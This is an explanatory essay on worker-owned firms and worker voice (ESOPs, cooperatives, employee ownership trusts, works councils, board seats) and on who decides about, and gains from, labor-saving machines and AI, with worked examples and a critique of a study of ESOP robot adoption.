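# Worker-owned firms and who gains from labor-saving technology

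## What workers can own or control, and where the savings from a machine can go

A worker-owned firm is a business in which the employees hold some or all of the ownership, directly or through a trust. It could be a bakery where every worker votes on whether to buy a new oven, or a large manufacturer whose staff hold shares in a retirement account but have almost no say in how the firm is run. Many other workers own no part of their firm but have some power over it. They may have a union contract, seats on the company's board, or a works council, which is a body elected by a workplace's employees that has a legal right to be consulted and, on some matters, to withhold consent. These arrangements matter when a machine or an AI system can save a firm money by taking over paid work, because somebody has to decide whether to buy it and who gets the savings. In a conventional firm, the outside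 investors or founder who control it make those decisions and are entitled to the profit.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that labor's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. This share is roughly the part of the sector's income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. The paper links the decline to automation.

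### Income, control and job security

Ownership combines several rights. *Employee Ownership and Promotive Voice*, a management paper, sorts them into equity (shares, dividends, profit sharing), influence (votes, board membership, a part in operating decisions) and information. A slightly different grouping is more useful for automation. An income right is a claim on the firm's profit or on the value of its shares. A control right is the power to make or block a decision, such as buying a machine or dismissing a worker. Job security is a promise or rule that limits dismissal, and a worker can have it without owning shares or having a vote.

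Official British guidance, *Employee ownership businesses*, uses "employee ownership" only where all employees have both a financial stake and a say in how the firm runs. Americans use the term more loosely, and the most common American form usually gives employees a financial stake but no such say.

Profit sharing is the simplest income right. The employer pays staff a bonus that rises and falls with profit, but they get no vote and no protection from dismissal. Many conventional firms offer it. In survey data from *What We Know from Recent Research* (Blasi and Kruse, 2025), 34 percent of US employees outside employee stock ownership plans report receiving it.

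An employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, is a US retirement plan that holds company shares in trust for employees. Typically, a private company sets one up when its owner wants to retire. A loan pays for the owner's shares, and the company repays it out of earnings over several years. As the debt shrinks, shares move into individual employees' accounts, and each employee receives the market value of their shares on retiring or leaving. Most employees pay nothing for the shares. Blasi and Kruse estimate that about 3,400 private companies have a majority or all of their shares in an ESOP; in stock-market companies, the plans typically hold less than 2 percent. A machine that raises the company's value benefits everyone with an account, in proportion to the shares they hold. But an employee who loses a job to the machine cashes out and misses most of what it earns afterwards.

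An ESOP can make employees owners without giving them much control. The board appoints the ESOP's trustee, and in practice the trustee votes for the directors the board nominates, as *Who controls an ESOP?*, a guide from the National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), explains. Management runs the business. According to NCEO's *What voting rights do ESOP participants have?*, employees of a private company must have a vote on a few rare events, such as a merger, a liquidation or the sale of substantially all the assets. The law does not require a vote on buying robots or laying people off. A company may choose to give its employees fuller voting rights, but it does not have to.

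The usual form of worker ownership in Britain is the employee ownership trust, which holds a controlling stake for all employees together, with no individual accounts. Nuttall's *An Introduction to the Employee Ownership Trust* explains that employees normally receive their part of the profit as a cash bonus and have no shares to sell when they leave. Until the trust has paid the former owner for the shares, profit must also cover that debt, so early savings from automation may do more to speed repayment than to raise bonuses. Trustees must use their control for the benefit of all employees. Nuttall recommends a trustee board with equal numbers from senior management and the workforce, but managers still make the daily decisions. The British government worried that some former owners were keeping control by running the trust themselves. According to the policy paper *Taxation of Employee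 Ownership Trusts and Employee Benefit Trusts* (2024), a sale since 30 October 2024 qualifies for tax relief only if the seller gives up that control.

A worker cooperative links income and control most closely. Each member buys a stake and has one vote, regardless of seniority or pay. Many cooperatives admit new workers to membership only after a trial period, so a cooperative can also have employees with neither a stake nor a vote. The best-known cooperative group is Mondragon, in Spain. *Worker Co-ops*, a guide by the US cooperative trade association NCBA CLUSA, describes a smaller example, Alvarado Street Bakery in Petaluma, California, where every major investment in technology goes through a democratic decision. "You have to make the case to workers, even for efficiency gains," its chief executive, Bryan Long, said. The members first bought machinery when a rival closed and its customers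 came to them, and their wages went up. The source favors cooperatives, and the bakery's orders were growing, so the machines threatened no one's job. A vote on a machine that would make a fifth of the members redundant would be a harder test, because the majority could outvote them.

Works councils give workers some control but no income, the reverse of an ESOP. Jäger and Schoefer's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026) reports that employees in Germany may elect a council in any establishment with at least five workers, and that about 40 percent of German workers have one. On certain matters the employer can act only if the council agrees. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* gives working hours, leave, health protection and the introduction of monitoring devices, including software, as examples. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.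 The Act, in the English text published by the German legal information service juris, gives each side an equal number of seats on the committee and adds an independent chair, who votes only to break a tie. It also forbids strikes between a council and an employer.

The purchase of a labor-saving machine is not one of those examples. A council's veto over AI tends to depend on what the system does besides saving labor. In *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), the law firm Covington tells employers to expect a general duty to inform the council in every project. Co-determination, the right to withhold consent, often applies when the system affects conduct or health and safety, or can monitor staff. A program that replaces a clerk may need the council's consent if it could also log the remaining clerks' keystrokes.

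Board seats give workers a say in larger decisions. In German firms with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers' representatives must hold a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. In firms with more than 2,000 employees they must hold half, but shareholders have the tie-breaking vote and can therefore always win if they vote together.

A union technology agreement is a collective agreement that sets terms for introducing technology, such as notice, retraining, job guarantees or payment. It can give workers written job security for the length of the contract, and a union can usually strike for this, but it need not give them ownership or an ongoing vote in the firm. Workers do not seek such terms over every new tool. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Hollywood's screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time without devaluing their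 skill, but resisted AI, which threatened to devalue it. Their resistance included a long strike in 2023.

| Arrangement | Income right | Control right | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional firm | None beyond wages | None | Only what law or contract provides |
| Profit sharing | A bonus tied to profit | None | None |
| ESOP | Value of shares, mostly on leaving | Usually none over machines or jobs | None by itself |
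| Employee ownership trust | A bonus from profit | Indirect, through trustees | None by itself |
| Worker cooperative | Share of profit and a capital stake | One vote per member | Depends on the members' votes |
| Works council | None | Consultation; consent on some matters | A say in dismissal procedures |
| Board seats | None | A vote that shareholders can defeat | None by itself |
| Technology agreement | A payment, if the union wins one | Whatever the contract specifies | A guarantee, if the union wins one |

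Firms can combine these arrangements. An ESOP company can have a union, and a German firm can have a works council, worker seats on the board and a profit-sharing scheme at once.

### Who can receive the saving

Suppose a bakery employs 25 people at $40,000 a year each. Five of them pack bread, and a machine could do the packing for $150,000 a year, including the lease, power and repairs. The bakery would no longer pay the five packers' $200,000 in wages, so it would save $50,000 a year.

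Most of the $150,000 goes to the machine's supplier. If the supplier has few rivals, it can raise its price towards $200,000, leaving the bakery almost nothing to divide, whoever owns it. At the original price, $50,000 is left. The owners can keep it as profit, pay the 20 remaining workers $2,500 more each, or spend $40,000 of it on keeping one packer and shortening everyone's week by nearly 5 percent at the same pay. They can also compensate the five packers, but even the whole $50,000 would give each only $10,000, a quarter of what a packer used to earn. The packers would still need other work, perhaps at the same bakery.

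Customers gain if the bakery lowers its prices, and competition may force it to once other bakeries have the same machine. The state also has a stake, because it taxes both wages and profits and may have to support the packers while they look for work. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US tax code taxes hiring people much more heavily than investing in the software that replaces them, so the state can lose money when a firm automates. It can also save money by automating the services it runs itself. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which machines take over tasks in publicly financed services as well as in private firms.

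Workers can also lose pay without losing their jobs, and a count of jobs wouldn't show that loss. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tool that guides untrained people through aircraft maintenance. Airlines might employ more mechanics, but their pay would fall because the work would no longer require the training that made mechanics scarce.

### Three questions, and why worker-owned firms help to answer them

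Three questions apply to any firm, whoever owns it: whether it adopts the technology, who loses work, and who receives the gain. Answering one tells us little about the others. A cooperative that rejects the packing machine keeps its packers but has no savings to share. A cooperative that buys the machine and moves its packers to other jobs may still pay most of the gain to the supplier.

Losing work here means displacement, the loss of a job or task to technology. When a restaurant has customers order on their phones, the waiters lose the task of taking orders, though all of them may still have jobs carrying plates. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* uses "displacement" only for tasks that move to machines, and assumes that everyone finds other work. Technology can also create new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this reinstatement, and attribute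 the slow growth of US employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

How much there is to share depends on how good the machine is. So-so automation replaces workers but raises productivity little. Supermarket self-checkout is the standard example. Customers scan and bag no better than the cashier did, but the store's wage bill falls. "It's a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device," Acemoglu told MIT News, in *Study: Automation drives income inequality*. In the bakery, a machine that cost $190,000 instead of $150,000 would be so-so. The packers would lose the same $200,000 in wages, but the bakery would save only $10,000. A firm that looked only at its costs would still buy it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also uses self-checkout to make the general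 point that where machines substitute easily for people, a small improvement in the technology can shift a great deal of work.

Comparisons between worker-owned and conventional firms come close to isolating the effect of ownership and control. A cooperative bakery and a conventional one can buy the same machine at the same price and sell bread to the same shops, but different people make the decisions and collect the gains. That difference may matter. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that managers sometimes automate to weaken well-paid workers' bargaining position, and may do so even where total output falls, provided shareholders' part of it grows enough. That motive should largely disappear where the workers are the shareholders.

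This test has two weaknesses. There are few worker cooperatives (Blasi and Kruse put their US workforce at roughly 10,000), so a few unusual firms can determine a result. Selection is the more serious problem, because the firms may have differed before their ownership changed. Blasi and Kruse report that 0 percent of ESOP employees had been laid off in the past year, compared with 6 percent of other employees, which they take to suggest greater job security. That may be right, but an ESOP often begins with a retiring owner and a business sound enough to repay a large loan, and such a business might have laid off few people under any owner. Companies that become employee ownership trusts are not a random sample either. Nuttall writes that most owners who sell to one are looking for a successor, and many want to preserve the firm's independence and character.

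Researchers can sometimes get around selection when a law changes who has power in some firms and not in others. In 1994, Germany abolished the one-third rule for board seats, but only for stock corporations founded after 10 August of that year. Jäger and Schoefer, with Jörg Heining, compared corporations founded just before that date with those founded just after it, which had little reason to differ otherwise. They found no detectable effect of the board seats on wages. Such cutoffs are rare even for board seats, and selection is harder to avoid in studies of worker cooperatives, which usually exist because someone wanted to form one.

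## What economic theory predicts when workers decide on automation

Economists began building formal models of worker-run firms in the late 1950s. They wanted to understand Soviet and Chinese collective farms and Yugoslavia's worker-managed factories, according to *Labor-Managed Firms*, a survey by Putterman (2006). A model avoids the selection problem, because two imaginary firms can be identical except for who runs them.

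Suppose a conventional firm and a worker cooperative each sell $7 million of goods a year and have $2 million of costs other than labor. Each has 100 workers who earn $50,000 a year. The conventional firm pays the remaining $5 million in wages and makes no profit, while the cooperative's members receive the $5 million as income. A supplier then offers both firms a system that costs $1 million a year and does the work of 40 people.

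### One system in two firms

The conventional firm dismisses 40 workers, saves $2 million in wages and pays $1 million for the system. Its owners gain $1 million a year and would gain at any price below $2 million.

A cooperative could do the same. If it expels 40 members, the other 60 divide $4 million and earn $66,667 each. Their combined gain is also $1 million, and they too would buy at any price below $2 million. The savings go to the remaining workers, but the 40 expelled members are no better off than if investors had dismissed them.

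If the cooperative keeps all 100 members and sells no more than before, each earns $40,000 for 60 percent of the hours. Hourly pay rises by a third while annual income falls by a fifth. A member close to retirement might gladly give up $10,000 a year for two extra days off a week, but one with a large mortgage might not.

The cooperative could also move the 40 workers to other work. It breaks even if each of them adds $25,000 of net value (extra sales minus any extra costs), because 40 times $25,000 covers the cost of the system. If each adds $35,000, $400,000 is left over, or $4,000 for every member. A conventional firm would keep the 40 workers only if each added at least the $50,000 it pays them.

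| What happens to the 40 | Result when the system costs $1 million a year | Highest price the firm would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional firm dismisses them | Owners gain $1 million | $2 million |
| Cooperative expels them | 60 members earn $66,667 each | $2 million |
| Cooperative shares out shorter hours | 100 members earn $40,000 for 60% of the hours | 100 times what a member would give up for the time off |
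| Cooperative redeploys them | 100 members earn $50,000 if each of the 40 adds $25,000 | 40 times the value each adds |

The thresholds differ because a firm that keeps the same people saves nothing on their pay and gains only from what they do with the freed time. A no-dismissal rule therefore screens out so-so automation. At a price of $1.9 million, the system would do the 40 workers' jobs at almost the same cost, but it would still earn a conventional firm's owners $100,000 a year. A cooperative that redeployed the 40 would need $47,500 of new value from each of them to break even, so it would probably decline.

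The rule can also lead the cooperative to reject worthwhile machines. Suppose the 40 workers could earn $45,000 each at a growing firm nearby but would add only $20,000 each in new jobs at the cooperative. A $1 million system would free them to do $1.8 million of work elsewhere, but the cooperative would turn it down. Voluntary buyouts could solve this. Paying each leaver $5,000 a year to make up the lost income would cost $200,000, and the remaining 60 would still gain $13,333 each. Where there are no other jobs nearby, however, the conventional firm's decision to automate looks worse than it does in the firm's accounts, because the firm pays $1 million for work that 40 people, now idle, could have done.

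Competition doesn't change the cooperative's threshold for automating, but it reduces what members earn if they refuse. If rivals automate and prices fall until the cooperative's sales are worth $6 million, members who refuse the system earn $40,000 for full-time work. The 40 would still have to add $25,000 each to justify buying it. Members can keep refusing as long as they accept the lower income, though some will leave for firms that pay $50,000. This analysis doesn't cover how dismissals across many firms would affect total demand.

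### Would members expel each other?

In *The Firm in Illyria* (1958, reprinted 1977), Benjamin Ward assumed that a worker-run firm maximizes income per member and gives no weight to the people it expels. Such a firm admits a new member only if that person brings in more than the average income, since otherwise everyone else's share falls.

This means the firm responds to a higher price by producing less. Suppose the 100th member of the cooperative adds $50,000 of sales, the same as the average income. If the product's price rises by 10 percent, that member adds $55,000. But total sales are now $7.7 million, other costs are still $2 million, and the average income is $57,000. The 100th member now pulls the average down, so the other 99 would earn more if they expelled that member.

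If offered the labor-saving system, Ward's firm would expel the 40 members it replaced. A prosperous Ward firm would automate more readily than a conventional firm. If its members earned $60,000 and the market wage was $50,000, replacing 40 of them would raise the others' income as long as the system cost less than $2.4 million a year. A conventional firm would pay no more than $2 million.

Few specialists now think that real cooperatives work this way. Ellerman (2018), in *On some alleged 'problems' and alleged 'solutions' in the labor-managed firm literature*, points out that the prediction depends entirely on the power to expel members without cause. Shareholders with a similar power would behave just as oddly, with the controlling group forcing the others to sell their shares at the old price when good news arrived. Ellerman, a committed advocate of workplace democracy, finds it silly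 to expect colleagues who meet every day to do what distant shareholders could not get away with. He quotes the economist Gregory Dow's observation that cooperatives usually respond to bad times with lower pay or hours and "rarely expel members except for poor work performance."

That is good evidence about recessions, when members share a loss that nobody chose. A profitable machine is a different kind of test, because 60 people could each gain $16,667 a year by abandoning the habit of sharing.

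Self-interest might still restrain members, who, as Putterman notes, may hesitate to vote for expulsions if they all face similar odds of being chosen. A member of the example firm would have a 60 percent chance of earning $66,667 and a 40 percent chance of having to find another job. On average, this beats a guaranteed $50,000 only if the other job pays more than $25,000, and a cautious member would want more than that. The threshold is the same as in the redeployment case because both calculations compare the value of 40 people's time with the $1 million system that replaces it.

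The best test of Ward's prediction about prices comes from the plywood cooperatives of the US Pacific Northwest. In the 1950s they made between a fifth and a quarter of the region's plywood, according to Pencavel's teaching notes, *Worker Cooperatives* (2018). Prices in the industry swung sharply. In real terms, logs cost about five times as much in 1979–80 as in 1970, but the increase had vanished by 1982. Craig and Pencavel's 1992 study of the mills, which Putterman considers probably the most rigorous on this question, found that the cooperatives changed their output less than conventional mills did when plywood prices changed. But it found strong evidence against Ward's prediction that they would produce less when prices rose.

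The more realistic starting assumption is therefore that a cooperative keeps its members, though members could reverse that choice. They could also agree on how to handle layoffs before they know whose jobs are at risk. Elster (1989) suggests that a cooperative could choose the criteria and then authorize a manager to decide when to apply them and to how many people.

### Members who leave early, and members who can't spread their risk

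Members whose jobs are safe may still disagree about an investment if some of them will leave before it pays off. The economists Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich described this horizon problem in 1970. They had in mind Yugoslav firms, whose workers received the current income but had no claim on the capital after they left.

Suppose the cooperative has bought the system and redeployed the 40, and now considers spending $1 million on tools for their new work. The tools last ten years and add $2,000 a year to each member's income. Paying for them out of this year's income costs each member $10,000. A member who stays ten years gets back $20,000, but one who retires after three gets only $6,000. Even ignoring interest, a majority will vote against the tools if most members expect to leave within five years. The theory therefore predicts that cooperatives will invest too little, especially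 in equipment that lasts a long time.

Ellerman agrees that this problem is real but thinks individual capital accounts solve it. The cooperative records each member's share of the reinvested income as a debt to that member. If the tools lose a tenth of their value each year, the member who retires after three years is still owed $7,000 and comes out $3,000 ahead. Mondragon's cooperatives have such accounts, and Ellerman traces four independent discoveries of the idea.

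The accounts postpone the difficulty until a member leaves, when the cooperative must find $7,000 in cash although the money is tied up in tools. *Self-financing in Labor-managed Firms (LMFs)* (2007) argues that economists have given this repayment problem too little attention, and proposes that cooperatives issue bonds. Olesen (2007) thinks full repayment could even cause overinvestment, because the majority will set exit terms in its own favor.

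Departing members could instead sell their place to a newcomer, who would pay more to join a well-equipped firm. In *The Labor-Managed Firm* (2018), Dow shows that, with a competitive market for memberships, a cooperative would make the same investments as a conventional firm. All members would support these investments, regardless of when they planned to leave. The plywood cooperatives did sell memberships, but Putterman reports that such markets are rare and work imperfectly. One reason is that a new worker may be unable to afford a price high enough to reward the departing member.

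The horizon problem matters little when a firm leases a system by the year, as in the main example, because the costs and benefits arrive together. AI software sold by subscription therefore raises the problem less than a production line does. A cooperative might still have to pay to reorganize its work or retrain people before it sees the benefits.

Risk is harder to avoid. Suppose the system has a 60 percent chance of working and a 40 percent chance of failing after the firm has paid the first year's $1 million. If it works, the 40 redeployed workers add $50,000 each, for a net gain of $1 million to either firm. The average gain across both outcomes is $200,000. An investor with shares in a hundred companies would accept that bet, but a cooperative member would be staking a fifth of a year's pay on the same firm that provides their job and holds some of their savings.

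For this reason, the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis worried that cooperatives would be too cautious about innovation, as Dow (2025) explains in *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me*. Borrowing only partly solves the problem. Lenders want members to have a large stake of their own, because people who have little to lose may gamble with borrowed money, but a large stake puts more of each member's savings at risk. Dow adds that a cooperative with a big loan is tempted to run its equipment down, pay out the proceeds as income and default. Because lenders and leasing companies know this, cooperatives are at the greatest disadvantage in industries that need a lot of capital. Replacing 40 of a firm's 100 workers with a machine makes the firm more capital-intensive.

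These models are better at explaining why cooperatives are rare than at predicting how existing ones will behave. Dow's review finds that cooperatives are often at least as productive as similar conventional firms and at least as likely to survive, which suggests that excessive caution does not usually ruin them. But the evidence comes from cooperatives that managed to raise the money to start.

### Bargaining after the firm has paid

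When workers have bargaining power but no ownership, a different problem arises, known as hold-up. Grout (1984) modeled it in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*.

If the conventional firm and a union could sign a binding contract before the firm leased the system, they could divide the $1 million gain and both be better off. If they can't, and the firm must pay the $1 million lease whatever happens once it has signed, the union can then bargain over the full $2 million saving. If the union wins half, it takes $1 million and the owners break even. If it can win more than half, the owners foresee a loss and don't lease the system, so neither side gains.

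Grout showed that a firm in this position invests as if capital cost more than its actual price. For a single machine with price *K* and resale value *R*, facing a union that wins a fraction *b* of whatever is at stake, the implied cost is:

(*K* − *bR*) / (1 − *b*)

With a price of $1 million, no resale value and a union share of one half, the implied cost is $2 million, exactly what the system saves. If the firm could recover half the price, the implied cost would fall to $1.5 million and the firm would buy. If it could recover the full price, the union's power would not affect the decision. A custom-built production line is therefore much more exposed to hold-up than software that a firm can cancel. Grout also found that the lack of a binding contract always lowers the owners' profit. It makes the union better off if the union's power is below a critical level, and worse off if its power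 is above that level.

The threat works only if the machine still needs workers to run it. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020), in *Robots and Worker Voice*, point out that a robot needing few operators gives workers little leverage. A strong union could then lead the firm to automate more. If it raised pay from $50,000 to $60,000, replacing 40 people would save $2.4 million instead of $2 million. Job protection may also encourage automation. One advantage of hiring people is that a firm can adjust their number when demand changes, and a rule that prevents this may lead an employer to buy a robot instead of filling the next vacancy.

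Belloc and colleagues describe the evidence on hold-up as mixed. Several studies find less investment in unionized firms, and others find no effect. The comparison of German corporations founded before and after the 1994 cutoff found more physical capital where workers had board seats, the opposite of what hold-up would suggest. However, board seats give workers information and a voice but don't by themselves let them stop production.

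In a cooperative, the members who run the machine also paid for it, so they gain nothing by demanding higher pay once it is installed. The problem instead arises between the firm and its lenders, who have to worry about what members will do once they have the money.

### Machines as a means of control

In all these arguments, a firm buys technology to save money or make more goods. Radical economists add that employers also choose it to strengthen their hold over workers. Marglin, in *Knowledge and Power* (1984), restates the thesis of his 1974 essay "What Do Bosses Do?" that employers divided work into small, specialized tasks more to gain control than to raise efficiency. Bowles, in *The Production Process in a Competitive Economy* (1985), builds a mathematical model of the firm around a conflict of interests between employers and workers. Marx had already called machines "the weapon employed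 by the capitalist to quell the revolt of specialized labour," a line quoted by Belloc and colleagues.

Suppose the system costs $2.1 million a year, $100,000 more than the wages it saves. A conventional firm might still buy it if the remaining 60 workers became easier to replace and had to accept $2,500 less each. The pay cuts would save another $150,000 and leave the owners $50,000 ahead. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this motive to some managers. In a cooperative with no hired workers, the $150,000 would come out of the members' own pay.

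Economic historians have disputed Marglin's historical account, and it is hard to establish an employer's motives for adopting any particular machine. Technologies that only monitor people offer a clearer case. Bowles and Gintis reasoned that conventional firms monitor too much. Owners count both supervision and higher wages as costs, but supervision uses up real resources, while a higher wage only moves money from owner to worker. On this view, a cooperative should buy less surveillance software than a conventional firm.

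In a 100-person cooperative that shares its profits equally, a member who works harder and produces an extra $1,000 receives only $10 of it. Pencavel describes the traditional objection that members will therefore slack off and the firm will need supervisors. The usual reply is that members watch each other, because a lazy colleague costs them money. Evidence from plywood mills gives this reply some support. A 1995 study by Craig and Pencavel, which Putterman cites, found that productivity was 6 to 14 percent higher in worker-owned mills than in conventional ones.

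Workers may also choose to automate different jobs than a conventional firm would. Belloc and colleagues argue that worker representation directs automation towards unhealthy and unpleasant tasks. If the 40 jobs were in a hot, noisy paint shop, the cooperative's members might accept the system even if the gains from redeployment fell slightly short of its cost. A conventional firm would have the same reason to automate only if the bad conditions forced it to pay more or made it hard to find staff.

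### Majority votes and hired workers

Investors in a company can usually agree that they want its value to rise, but workers may disagree about pay, hours, safety and which jobs to keep. In *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, Hansmann (1998) concludes that employee ownership can be efficient in a wide range of circumstances if the employees in control have very similar interests, but that other forms of ownership usually do better if they don't. The plywood cooperatives fit this pattern. Pencavel notes that every member earned the same hourly rate and worked the same number of hours.

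Automation can divide even a workforce like that. If everyone knows that the system will replace the 40 clerks and not the 60 technicians, members no longer face equal odds of being replaced, and the technicians have enough votes to expel the clerks. Suppose a different system, also costing $1 million, would replace 60 people and save $3 million. Its net gain is twice as large, but the threatened members are the majority and could vote it down, because each member has one vote regardless of how much they stand to gain or lose.

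Members can settle a disagreement over automation by compensating those who lose from it, but bargaining takes time, and each group has a reason to exaggerate its losses. *Democratic Innovation in Mondragon* (Frey, Gnisa and Lopez, 2026) describes another way to limit the harm from disagreement, in which members vote on strategy and leave operating decisions to managers. Majority voting may also affect how gains are divided. Michael Kremer suggested in 1997 that less productive members use their votes to narrow pay differences, which encourages the most productive to leave. Lower-paid members who kept their jobs might then receive a disproportionate share of any savings from automation.

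Successful automation also gives members a reason to stop admitting new ones. Before the system arrived, members earned $50,000 a year, the same as hired workers. In the cooperative that shrank to 60 members, each now earns $66,667. When one retires, the other 59 can admit a replacement on equal terms or hire someone for $50,000 and share the remaining $16,667. If hired workers replace 30 members, the remaining 30 earn $83,333 each, and if they replace 59, the one remaining member earns $1.05 million.

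Ben-Ner set out this argument in *On the stability of the cooperative type of organization* (1984). He concluded that a cooperative that is allowed to hire workers is likely to turn into a conventional firm, even if it is the more productive of the two, and that a competitive market for memberships would not generally prevent this. Economists call this process degeneration. Putterman reports that few cooperatives have followed the predicted path exactly, but some, including plywood mills, have sold themselves to investors. Olympia Veneer, the first plywood cooperative, was founded in 1921 and sold to the United States Plywood Corporation in 1954 after about thirty very successful years.

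A cooperative's decisions about machines can change before it degenerates completely, because the no-dismissal rule weakens as the number of hired workers grows. If all 40 of the workers at risk were hired, the cooperative could dismiss them without expelling any members, and would pay up to $2 million for the system, as the conventional firm would. If half were hired and half were members who would add $25,000 each in new jobs, it would pay up to $1.5 million.

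### Where the predictions conflict

| Argument | Adoption | Who loses work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward's income-per-member firm | As much as a conventional firm, or more | Expelled members | Remaining members |
| No-dismissal cooperative | Only if the freed time is valuable | No members | All members |
| Horizon problem | Too little long-lived equipment | Few people at first | Members who stay long enough |
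| Undiversified risk | Too little untried technology | Few people at first | All members, but less |
| Grout's hold-up | Less where workers bargain after the purchase | Fewer people, but fewer gains to share | Workers, until investment stops |
| Control | More by conventional firms that want power over staff | Workers with bargaining power | Owners |
| Hansmann's unlike workers | Depends on who has the majority | The minority | The majority |
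| Ben-Ner's degeneration | Approaches the conventional firm's level | Hired workers | A shrinking group of members |

The theories disagree most about firms where workers have power but not ownership. These firms should have fewer machines if hold-up is the dominant effect, and more if higher wages or employers' desire for control dominates. Finding more robots in such firms would count against hold-up, but it wouldn't show whether workers had welcomed the robots or employers had bought them to depend less on the workers. Evidence on whether the robots followed strikes, and whether they took over the most unpleasant jobs or the best-paid ones, would help distinguish these two explanations.

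A finding that cooperatives automate less would be just as ambiguous. Members might be rejecting so-so machines, which replace workers but barely raise productivity, or they might be short of credit, close to retirement or afraid of risk. The type of technology helps to separate these explanations. Members close to retirement should be reluctant to buy long-lived equipment (the horizon problem), but this should have little effect on yearly subscriptions. Fear of risk should matter less for a machine that rivals have already tested. A no-dismissal rule should discourage even a cheap, proven, leased system if the workers it replaces have no other useful work to do.

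A cooperative that has never expelled a member may still have dismissed hired workers each time it bought a machine, so a study of displacement has to count both groups.

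## Do employee-owned companies adopt robots and AI more often?

US manufacturing plants owned by a company with an ESOP are more likely than other plants to advertise for workers with robotics or AI skills, according to *Corporate Governance, Ownership, and the Introduction of New Technology*, a set of workshop slides by Adrianto and Ben-Ner. Adrianto's CV lists this paper as "preliminary results." When Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2024) presented an earlier version, *Are Employee-Owned Firms Luddites?*, they knew of no previous research on automation in employee-owned firms.

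Employees in ESOPs seldom vote on whether to adopt machines, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of giving workers a right to income from the firm. Most theories about worker-run firms are instead about workers' control over decisions.

Adrianto and Ben-Ner used online job advertisements from 2010 to 2022 to infer which plants had robots or AI. They treated a plant as having robots if ten of its postings for production jobs included a term such as "robotics" or "robot programming." For AI, they searched for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision." They compared 975 companies with ESOPs (30,991 plants) with 93,040 conventional firms (341,735 plants).

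| | Conventional plants with the technology | ESOP plants with the technology | Odds ratio, basic controls | Odds ratio, further controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 0.46% | 1.96% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| AI | 0.54% | 2.35% | 2.6 | 1.4 (not significant) |

The basic controls are industry, local labor market and the number of jobs the plant advertised in its first year in the data. Adding controls for whether the company is publicly traded and whether it already had the other technology lowers the robot coefficient from 1.069 to 0.728 and the AI coefficient from 0.945 to 0.340. The AI result is then compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of adoption at ESOP plants to odds 2.6 times as high.

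The smaller figures aren't necessarily more accurate. If an ESOP makes a company more likely to adopt new technology in general, controlling for AI removes part of the ESOP's effect on robot adoption. But controlling for whether a company is publicly traded is better than leaving that control out, because public and private companies differ in many ways.

### Large ratios, small numbers

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, so 1.069 means that the odds are 2.9 times as high. The slides call this a "190% greater probability," which is generally wrong because odds and probabilities don't rise by the same percentage. If half of conventional plants had robots, their odds would be one to one, and odds 2.9 times as high would mean that 74 percent of ESOP plants had them, about one and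 a half times the probability.

When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities are nearly equal, so confusing them makes little numerical difference. The small number of plants with robots matters more here. About 5 in every 1,000 conventional plants had robots by this measure. An odds ratio of 2.9 implies about 13 in 1,000 for ESOP plants, and a ratio of 2.1 implies about 9. Some 98 percent of ESOP plants showed no sign of robots.

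With so few positive cases, a modest flaw in the measure can produce a large ratio. The ten-posting threshold may be one such flaw, because ESOP plants posted an average of 124 jobs each and conventional plants 30. If a tenth of all postings mentioned robots at both kinds of plant, the average ESOP plant would have 12 such postings and the average conventional plant three, so only the ESOP plant would meet the threshold. Controlling for postings in the first year corrects some of this, but it doesn't account for plants growing at different rates afterwards.

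Job postings also measure hiring, not use. A plant might never advertise for robot skills if it installed robots in 2005 and kept the same technicians, or if it pays a contractor to maintain its machines. A company that makes robots for sale, however, advertises for these skills constantly. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct measure. It linked individual plants' robot import records to confidential census data from 1992 to 2021, and found that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by roughly 8 percent. Matching the same import records to ESOP filings would be a much better way to test whether employee-owned companies adopt robots more often.

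### Big companies with small employee stakes

ESOP companies in the sample averaged 32 plants each, while conventional firms averaged fewer than four. A company with 32 plants can employ a robotics team, try a machine at one site and then install it at the others. Adrianto and Ben-Ner control for the size of the plant, which doesn't remove this advantage. High-skill jobs also made up 39 percent of ESOP plants' postings, against 26 percent at conventional plants, which suggests that the ESOP plants did different work to begin with.

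A few very large companies account for much of the result. Only 62 of the 975 ESOP companies had a collectively bargained plan, but those 62 owned about 40 percent of the ESOP plants with robots and nearly half of those with AI. Three quarters of the 62 were publicly traded. Because ESOPs hold only a small share of most publicly traded companies, many of these "employee-owned" plants belong to corporations that outside investors own almost entirely. None of the estimates isolates companies in which the ESOP holds a majority.

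Adrianto and Ben-Ner also followed 922 plants whose companies introduced an ESOP during the period, and compared them with similar plants elsewhere. This design is stronger because a company's permanent features, such as its industry, can't explain a change over time. In the year of the ESOP and the four years after it, the share of plants with robots rose by 0.6 percentage points more than at the comparison plants, and the share with AI by 0.7 points more. Both results are statistically significant, but they amount to only five or six additional plants with robots and six or seven with AI.

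Using census and pension data from 2002 to 2012, *Why do firms adopt employee ownership?* (2024) finds that the four largest firms in a concentrated industry are more likely to adopt an ESOP. A dominant, growing company might set up an ESOP and buy robots in the same few years because it could afford both, not because one led to the other.

Even so, the comparison is useful evidence against the idea that sharing ownership makes companies avoid new technology, since none of the main estimates points in that direction. The evidence that an ESOP causes a company to automate more is much weaker.

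### Jobs after the technology arrives
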